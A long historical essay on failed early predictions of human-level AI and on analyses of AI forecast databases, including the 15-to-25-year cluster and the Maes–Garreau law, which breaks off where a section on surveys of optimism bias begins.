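# Over-optimistic AI predictions, from the Dartmouth proposal to the Maes–Garreau law

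## What the founders of AI predicted, and what followed

People have predicted human-level artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the mid-1950s. The term means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do, which later writers often call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Several founders of the field expected it within a few decades, but the dates they gave passed without it. People still cite those missed predictions as a reason to distrust anyone who expects such a machine soon. Some writers who collected the predictions concluded that forecasters always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Others held that forecasters place it just inside their own lifetimes, an idea that Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned into the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007.

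In these discussions, an optimistic prediction is one that human-level AI will arrive soon, whether or not the forecaster expects to like the result. A timeline prediction gives a date or a number of years, and it fails if nobody has built the machine by then. That rule is hard to apply to the founders because some gave no date, some hedged with "may", and some predicted a narrower feat, such as winning at chess, that a machine could manage without being generally intelligent. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

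### The Dartmouth proposal

The field took its name from a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It asked for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. They would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The plan was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal didn't say when that would happen. Its only dated claim was that the right people, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the group's goals.

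The Dartmouth proposal did not promise a thinking machine by September 1956, and its optimism is clearer in a remark about hardware. It said that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the bigger obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have."

John McCarthy, who had the idea for the Dartmouth meeting, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for. He also recalled that most people came for short visits that only partly overlapped, and that they did no real joint work and wrote no report. Only two groups brought results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play checkers. Some later work did grow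 out of the summer. Marvin Minsky suggested geometry as a test case, and Herbert Gelernter of IBM had a geometry theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy took an idea from Newell, Simon and Shaw that led to Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers used for decades. He thought the direct scientific yield was "meager" and that the name "artificial intelligence" was the more important result. Judged strictly, the summer missed its target, though a more generous judgment could count the work of the next three years.

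Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to assess the Dartmouth proposal as an informed reader would have in 1955, and were rather impressed. The proposers were as close to experts as the subject had, some had built working machines, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. Their confidence seemed to rest on an unstated analogy between intelligence and other complicated problems, which they were used to approaching by making a simple model and then refining it. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be harder. There were some grounds for doubt even then, because the IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had 73,728 bits of memory, and anyone who expected intelligence from a machine of that size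 had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

Armstrong and his co-authors nonetheless called the predictions very wrong. That judgment seems right for the proposal's underlying expectation that these problems would be solved quickly, but too harsh for the one sentence that gave a timeframe.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell made bolder predictions. On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and he and Newell published the text as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. This was a prediction of human-level AI, or close to it, but it had no date. He also made four narrower predictions, all for the next ten years.

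The best-known prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition." Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and that no program could yet play even decent amateur chess. The prediction came true in May 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½.

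Even if a computer had beaten the world chess champion by the predicted date, the win would not have meant what the early researchers thought. Many of them believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding intelligence. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and drew on a large store of specialised chess knowledge. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admitted that the result stunned him but still called computers "really quite dumb." In the same pair of articles, Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited the machine's improvement since 1996 mainly to better chess knowledge, and agreed that computers remained far behind people in complex everyday settings.

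Simon and Newell also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." In the early 1960s, Gelernter's geometry program came closest, with a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. One eminent reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed this proof, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960, Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. That forecast failed in 1963, and by 1967 no computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem.

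The prediction about music is harder to score. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value." The University of Illinois already had a machine that composed, and Simon reported that a "competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting, in a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist. But he and Newell did not name the critics or set a threshold. Nothing suggests that critics in general had accepted computer music as having such value by 1967, though a determined defender could have claimed success at almost any time.

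The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs. Psychologists were slow to adopt this approach. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where such work might have been expected, and found that the center ran no simulations of thinking as late as 1969. One reason was that debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours that its computer was in use in an average week in 1965–66. The idea that thinking is a kind of computation spread widely only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s.

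Contemporaries objected at once. Simon and Newell (1958), *Letter to the Editor*, report that the mathematician Richard Bellman thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon never backed down. In an email exchange forty years later, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. His defence has some merit for the general direction of the predictions, at least in chess and psychology, but very little for the claim that they would come true "within ten years".

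### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." He wrote it in 1960, in an essay called "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", so it fell due in 1980. Writers usually date it to 1965, which is the date of a reprint. For example, AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on a website that tracks such predictions, dates it to 1965 and lists it as due in 1985. No machine came close to fulfilling the prediction by either 1980 or 1985.

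The sentences around it are about jobs. Simon expected employers to divide work between people and machines by comparative advantage, with each doing what it is *relatively* best at. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times faster than a person but digs ditches only twice as fast, its time is worth more on the accounts, so the person digs. Simon thought people would keep their advantage in work that requires adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

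Given this context, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. The doubt is only partly justified. As the ditch-digging case shows, people can keep a comparative advantage over a machine that beats them at everything, so the forecast about jobs does not limit the forecast about capability. The sentence was not a slip either, because Simon made a similar claim in another statement from 1960. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes it in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Simon said that in "much less than 25 years" there would be the technical means to replace "any and all human functions in organizations."

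The context rules out the popular view that Simon expected machines to take everybody's job. His technical prediction failed, but his economic one, which most people who quote him leave out, did well. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, compared the essay with the economy that developed and judged that its predictions "hold up remarkably well."

### Minsky in 1961, 1967 and 1970

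Minsky's reputation for wild forecasting rests on three statements that vary widely in quality. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime." The word "may" means the statement cannot strictly be wrong, but if he expected this to happen, the deadline passed when he died in 2016.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction was plainly wrong. Because it was also published under his own name, it is probably the clearest single example of a founder's over-optimism.

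People tend to use a statement from *Life* magazine instead. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach also quoted him as saying that the machine's powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level. According to the article, other researchers thought this a little wishful and asked for 15 years. Minsky's prediction therefore meant a machine by 1978, and theirs meant one by 1985.

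Minsky denied having said it and, according to one historian, wrote a long rebuttal at the time. There are good reasons to believe him. The article was about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Darrach misspelled its name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald." He wrote that the robot, given suitable equipment, could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. He also described watching it roll along a hallway, look into offices and push a block off a platform. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that the team had been switching computer systems during Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

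It is still unclear what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him saying so before 1981, and no copy of the rebuttal. But a disputed quotation from such an unreliable article is poor evidence, and the 1967 statement supports the same point.

### I. J. Good's moving date

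The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good is less famous for his forecasts than Simon or Minsky, but unlike them, he kept publishing new ones. Muehlhauser collected four of his forecasts.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | a machine that could be taught to design better machines, and an explosive advance in science | 1978 |
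| 1965 | an "ultraintelligent machine", able to far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity | more likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | an ultraintelligent machine | about 1994, give or take 10 years |

In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's predicted date moved sixteen years later. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but each is at least as demanding as human-level AI or leads quickly to it. Good was more careful than his contemporaries. He gave ranges, and his 1959 guess applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. The ranges were still too early, and the last ended in 2004.

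### Doubters at the time

These men's predictions do not represent the whole field. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution. Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do with the right program. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" When researchers finally surveyed computer scientists, in 1972, the answers varied widely.

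Dreyfus's 1965 report, which also checked Simon's predictions, gave the fullest warning. Dreyfus argued that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had all followed the same course, "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and that the difficulties had a common source. He said that people use context to interpret ambiguous sentences, tell the essential from the accidental, and are dimly aware of much that they never consciously examine, whereas the programs of the day had to search through possibilities one by one. Progress on the easy problems therefore did little to help solve the hard ones.

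AI researchers mostly ignored or misdescribed Dreyfus's report, and he did not help his case by comparing their work to alchemy. Decades later, Muehlhauser found the report largely right, as did Armstrong and colleagues. The latter pointed out that, by any reasonable test available in advance, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than a philosopher with no background in computing, yet Dreyfus proved more reliable. Dreyfus did overreach in concluding that real progress would need computers "of an entirely different sort," since the neural networks behind the field's revival in the 2010s run on digital computers. Muehlhauser reads him more charitably, suggesting that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the 1960s.

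### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after results disappoint. The first cuts hit machine translation, on which five US agencies had spent about $16 million in a decade. In 1966 a scientific panel advising the US government reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Funding then largely stopped. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile report for Britain's Science Research Council, after which the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. That year Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, the main American funder of AI, from funding work without a direct military use.

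Many accounts group these events into a first AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980, but Haigh disputes that it happened. Membership of the main professional group for AI researchers in the United States almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, well into the supposed winter. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of the field, counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. The accounts differ partly because they focus on different groups. The few laboratories that had depended on generous ARPA funding suffered most, and their members later wrote many of the memoirs, while AI as a discipline was spreading to other universities. The histories agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to be wary of predictions like Simon's.

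The later AI winter, which nobody disputes, followed a boom in expert systems. These programs apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists to one narrow task. The computer maker DEC used the most prominent one to turn customers' orders into correct machine configurations. Together with a related program, it was claimed to save more than $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by 1988. The term "AI winter" dates from the middle of the boom. In 1984, on a conference panel titled "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which military projects failed, start-ups folded and researchers hurriedly renamed their work. He said some people were calling this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

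Much of it happened. The Pentagon abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to spend less on experts had to hire more experts to maintain the rules, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a two-decade slump.

This second bust is much weaker evidence about timeline predictions, though, than the failures of the 1960s. Buyers of expert systems were promised savings rather than a thinking machine. Minsky later complained in Edge's *Smart Machines* that each system served a single specialised purpose and that none had what a person would call general intelligence. Hardly anyone in those years was predicting a date for human-level AI. In a later collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three made between 1971 and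 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain's, and had little to do with expert systems.

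## Collections of predictions: the 15-to-25-year cluster and the Maes–Garreau law

The collection in which Muehlhauser noticed that gap came from a search paid for by the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter went through the literature from 1950 onwards and recorded 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used them to examine whether anyone is good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, and to test the 15-to-25-year saying and the Maes–Garreau law. Much of what people now repeat about AI forecasts comes from this paper, including one finding that both authors later agreed was a mistake.

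### Turning statements into dates

Most of the 257 predictions gave no date, and some were philosophical arguments that computers cannot think. Armstrong and Sotala kept the 95 that they could read as timelines, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If it named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year, and if it summarised several experts, he took the median expert's answer. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about machines a little below human level or far above it, because the list had about as many subhuman machines as superhuman ones.

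These rules left a lot to judgment. "Within thirty years" could mean a deadline thirty years away or a range with its midpoint at fifteen. In *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post that came before the paper, Armstrong (2012) called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later reread the statements by a different rule, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Taking midpoints can date "within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years", though people who use these phrases probably don't differ that much in when they expect AI. The median predicted date was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under AI Impacts', a large difference when the pattern in dispute is a cluster ten years wide.

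Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they plotted any. Research on expert judgment has found that experts do well on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive is guessing about a unique event and usually gets no feedback for decades. Many of the predictions also assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. That follows only if building AI would then require no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often did not justify this claim.

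### The cluster

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. The predictions still clustered somewhat at 16 to 25 years ahead, the range given for human-level AI by 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

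The usual explanation for predictions of 15 to 25 years is that the date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong before retirement. This explanation fits the range poorly, because a 40-year-old who says "in 20 years" will probably still be working when the date comes.

In a blog post, Armstrong tested a different stereotype, that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away. The data did not quite fit it, and he remarked that a range of 15 to 25 years would fit better. The paper then presented 15 to 25 years as the saying under test. Almost any scattered set of predictions has a ten-year stretch that contains more of them than any other, and a range chosen after looking at the plot will tend to match it. Armstrong ran no formal statistics because, he said, with so little data and so many possible biases, they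 would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty". That is a fair reason, but it means that the evidence for the cluster is only his reading of a chart.

### The mislabelled column

The paper's most damaging claim was that experts did no better than anyone else, since their predictions looked the same as those of journalists and amateurs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this comparison had never taken place (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). The published spreadsheet had no column that sorted people into experts and non-experts. It did have columns for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was on 62 predictions and missing from 33, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts. Sotala thought the label must have been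 mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both authors accepted the correction.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. AI researchers who backed a date with a model or an argument therefore counted as "non-experts". Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each counted as both, because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes did not. The "experts" included Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, but not the AI theorist Marcus Hutter.

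Grace thought the labels had some value as a guide to expertise, since only about ten of the 95 were obviously wrong in that respect (she had other doubts about another 30). But the paper had unintentionally compared predictions that rested on authority alone with predictions that did not. The two groups unsurprisingly look alike, since whether Kurzweil mentions hardware trends on a given day has little effect on the date he gives.

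Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by type of forecaster, and Grace published his figures with her correction. In the table, "AGI researchers" work directly on general intelligence, and "AI researchers" work on other parts of the field.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
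| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong concluded that every group except the last still favoured 10 to 25 years. That seems right for AGI researchers and futurists but is too strong for other AI researchers. Barely a quarter of their predictions fall in the new range, even though it is fifteen years wide instead of ten, and nearly as many lie more than 75 years away. The groups are also very small. AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% is seven predictions, and the 13% among "others" appears to be one prediction out of eight.

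After the correction, the claim that experts are indistinguishable from non-experts no longer holds. The corrected table doesn't establish that experts forecast better either, since it shows only that the groups differed, and nobody could yet say who was right. The predictions still disagree widely, and the table makes this clearer, because AI researchers outside AGI split almost evenly between the next few decades and the next century. Dates also still cluster modestly 10 to 25 years ahead, mostly among people with a professional or personal stake in AGI.

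The withdrawn finding is still repeated. Springer reprinted the paper in 2015, a year before the correction, which appeared only on a website. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and adds that there is "a clear prevalence" of predictions 15 to 25 years out. The RAND Corporation's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same finding when discussing whether anyone can calibrate AGI forecasts. Neither mentions the error. Both use the finding to argue for caution about precise dates, which the scatter of the predictions would have supported on its own.

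### Comparing predictions with failed predictions

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed. When Armstrong and Sotala plotted the time horizons of these predictions, they saw "an uncanny similarity" to those of the rest, and suspected that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as their predecessors. In his blog post, Armstrong argued more strongly that it would be extraordinarily unlikely for well-informed modern experts to arrive at the same spread of timelines as people who had been biased and wrong.

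The problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some predictions are more likely than others to enter the sample. A prediction fails only when its date passes, so short-range predictions fail first. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with an imaginary history. In each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and by the end of 2010 it has not arrived.

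| Year of prediction | "In 10 years" | "In 20 years" | "In 30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed in 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 |
| 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 | open until 2030 |

Three of the failed predictions were for 10 years ahead, two for 20 and one for 30. Their average horizon was about 17 years, compared with 20 for the full set. Short predictions are the most common among the failures, even though forecasters' habits did not change between 1980 and 2000.

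If forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed predictions should look shorter than the whole collection. If the two look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the recent predictions must include fewer long ones than the old predictions did, enough to cancel the difference. Taken at face value, the resemblance suggests that modern forecasters behave differently from earlier ones, the opposite of what they inferred. The distortion would be small if people predicted AI a few years ahead and wrote a century apart, but AI Impacts points out that in this database the typical prediction and the typical gap between predictions are both around twenty years.

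Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and there were no successful predictions to compare with the failures. If human-level AI does arrive, someone who said "in 20 years" exactly twenty years earlier will have been right, but that prediction will look just like the ones that failed.

A better test is to compare old and new predictions, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead. The shares of the two groups that expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The founders' generation was unusually optimistic, at least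 in what it published. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the later stability covers only a short period.

Forecasters who give the same number of years decade after decade may not be learning anything as time passes. AI Impacts accepts this as some evidence against their accuracy, but notes that some reasonable beliefs also produce the same forecast year after year. For example, a person who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will put the even-odds date about 23 years away. If ten years pass without AI and the person still believes the 3% figure, the answer will again be 23 years. That person isn't avoiding accountability, though one might ask why ten years of research didn't change their estimate.

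The comparison also leaves out many early sceptics. Armstrong found no pre-1990s prediction longer than fifty years, because people who doubted AI then tended to call it impossible. That claim has no date, so it is not among the 95 predictions. Later doubters were more inclined to say "in a century or two", which is specific enough to include. Some of the apparent growth in long predictions is therefore a change in how people express doubt.

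### Who is in the database

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results listed as if they were one person's prediction, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, statements that were not about general intelligence, and some entries that the original researchers seemed to have collected in a biased way. It also added a few predictions they had missed. The median date under Armstrong's rules stayed at 2030.

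The remaining problem is that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups, which Muehlhauser identified by sorting them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where members discussed how technology could transform humanity. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. His interviewees were varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But he asked them all roughly the same questions within about a year, so the series is closer to a small survey than to 23 independent public statements.

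The searchers probably found the predictions that were easiest for them to find. They worked for MIRI, which created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the 1990s futurists and wrote a great deal on the Extropy list. Muehlhauser suspected that people with friends in machine learning would have found a fairly different set, and he declined to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in this one.

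The psychological explanation for the 15-to-25-year cluster requires many people to have independently chosen dates that are a similarly convenient distance in the future. If a quarter of the sample spent years on the same mailing lists, they may have picked up their dates from one another, and the cluster could reflect one community's shared opinion. People who volunteer a date in public may also differ from people who give one only when asked.

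### The Maes–Garreau law

The claim that forecasters place AI just inside their own lifetimes began with a 1993 talk that left no written record. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. She gave the talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in whose group she had been a postdoctoral researcher, attended and later described it in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched in every case.

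Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she plotted, how she chose them, or how close the matches were. The festival catalogue, in Ars Electronica's online archive, has a piece by her called "Building Artificial Creatures", but its title suggests a different subject. Brooks described the talk as a friendly witness who enjoyed the joke.

Fourteen years later Kevin Kelly tried to rebuild the evidence. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, he charted every prediction he could find of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would change the world in ways no one can imagine. He defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true within the lifetime of the person who made it, and stated the law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point." The law's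 second name comes from Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies too.

Kelly's own chart gives this law little support. Only half of the predictions, rather than most, fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100. A shorter assumed lifespan could not have raised that share. He also said that he had not looked at many predictions about other technologies. Maes thought her colleagues chose dates within their lifetimes because they wanted to be saved from death, whereas Kelly suggested that people find it hard to picture the world after they are gone, and so place whatever they can picture before then.

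Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. They subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI, counting a difference of zero as a perfect fit. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of zero, and they concluded that the evidence did not support the law. An earlier count by Sotala, which used only one prediction per person, had found 6 of 37 (16%) within that range. The predicted dates in that count ranged from 41 years before the forecaster's expected death to 184 years after it.

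Armstrong and Sotala tested Maes's observation, which was about an exact match between the predicted date and the forecaster's expected year of death. Kelly's law requires only that the date fall within the forecaster's lifetime. If a 45-year-old who can expect to live another 35 years predicts AI in 20, the prediction fits Kelly's law, but it counts as a miss in Armstrong and Sotala's test because it falls 15 years before the expected year of death.

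Sotala did make a count that bears on Kelly's version, which he reported in the discussion under *AI timeline predictions*. Assuming that everyone would live to 80, he found that 31 of 65 predictions put AI within the forecaster's lifetime. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did. Both results fall short of "most", but the count is somewhat biased against the law. Where Sotala did not know a forecaster's age, he included the prediction only if its date was so late that the person would obviously be dead, so all of those cases counted against the law.

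Even a clear majority would have proved little about fear of death. Many forecasters are in their thirties, forties or fifties, and many predictions are for a few decades ahead. If forecasters and predictions were paired at random, a large share of the predicted dates would still fall within the forecaster's lifetime. A reader of Sotala's figures asked how many would do so by chance, and Sotala, judging from a plot, thought it was roughly the number he had found. Evidence that mortality shapes the dates would have to show that they change with the forecaster's age.

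In the edited database, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted time to AI, which is practically zero. If everyone placed AI at the end of their own life, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation would be close to −1. Kelly's looser version implies a weaker negative correlation, since a 70-year-old has fewer years left than a 30-year-old. A few predictions of AI centuries from now could obscure a real but modest effect in a sample this small, but they could hardly hide the near-perfect match that Brooks described.

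Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that her sample consisted of people who predicted mind uploading, a technology that would save them personally if it came in time. Human-level AI would not save forecasters so directly, so they have less reason to want it before they die. The law could therefore hold for uploading, and perhaps for the Singularity, but fail for human-level AI. The chart Maes showed in Linz would have been the best evidence for this narrower claim.

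## Surveys and group comparisons as a test of optimism bias

Maes thought her colleagues' dates for mind uploading came from hope. People often explain early dates for human-level AI in the same way, as a product of optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate one's chances of good outcomes and underestimate one's chances of bad ones. A list of old predictions can't test this explanation, because the dates alone don't show whether they came from hope, ignorance or a need for funding. Surveys and comparisons between groups are more useful because they show who gives early dates.

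### Two biases and what they predict

The classic evidence comes from *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. The list included desirable events, such as owning a home or living past 80, and undesirable ones, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. Overall, the students rated their own chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Either result would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

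Later researchers questioned how much this proves. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), a cautionary note with the same main title, shows that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for statistical reasons alone. Suppose one student in ten will get a disease and everyone knows who. Nine in ten will truthfully rate their risk below average, and if the answer scale doesn't go high enough for the tenth to report their full risk, the group as a whole will look too optimistic. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* adds that people tend to underestimate their chances of rare events, including good ones. Nobody has lived to see human-level AI, so it isn't obvious which way this effect would shift people's estimates of their own chances of seeing it.

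Weinstein's result also doesn't transfer directly to AI dates. His students compared their own prospects with other people's, but human-level AI will arrive in the same year for everyone. People apply a looser version to AI, in which wanting something to happen makes it seem closer than it is. That could explain early dates only from people who want AI to arrive, and by the same reasoning, people who dread it should expect it later.

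The planning fallacy, which does not depend on hope in this way, is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave if everything went as badly as possible. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger.

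In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they made students connect their past experience to the new prediction. They also found that observers who were asked when somebody else would finish gave dates that were too late. By the same reasoning, we would expect the people building AI to give dates that are too early, and outsiders not to, whatever either group hopes for.

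The thesis students took about 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. At that rate, something predicted to take 20 years would take about 33. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty, so an error the size of the students' would explain only a small part of theirs. Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer (a correlation of 0.77), so a biased group's predictions can still be informative about the order in which things will happen.

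Several other explanations compete with these two. They differ in which people they expect to give early dates.

| Explanation | Who should give earlier dates |
|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | People who expect AI to turn out well |
| Planning fallacy | People who are building it |
| Publication | People who volunteer a date, compared with people who are asked for one |
| Self-selection | People who chose to work on AGI, even before they started |
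| Better information | People closest to the research, and their dates should prove more accurate |
| Incentives | People who gain money or attention from an early date |

### Do hopeful people expect AI sooner?

The direct test of wishful thinking would be to ask people when AI will arrive and how good it will be, and then compare each person's two answers. None of the surveys below reports that comparison, although several come close.

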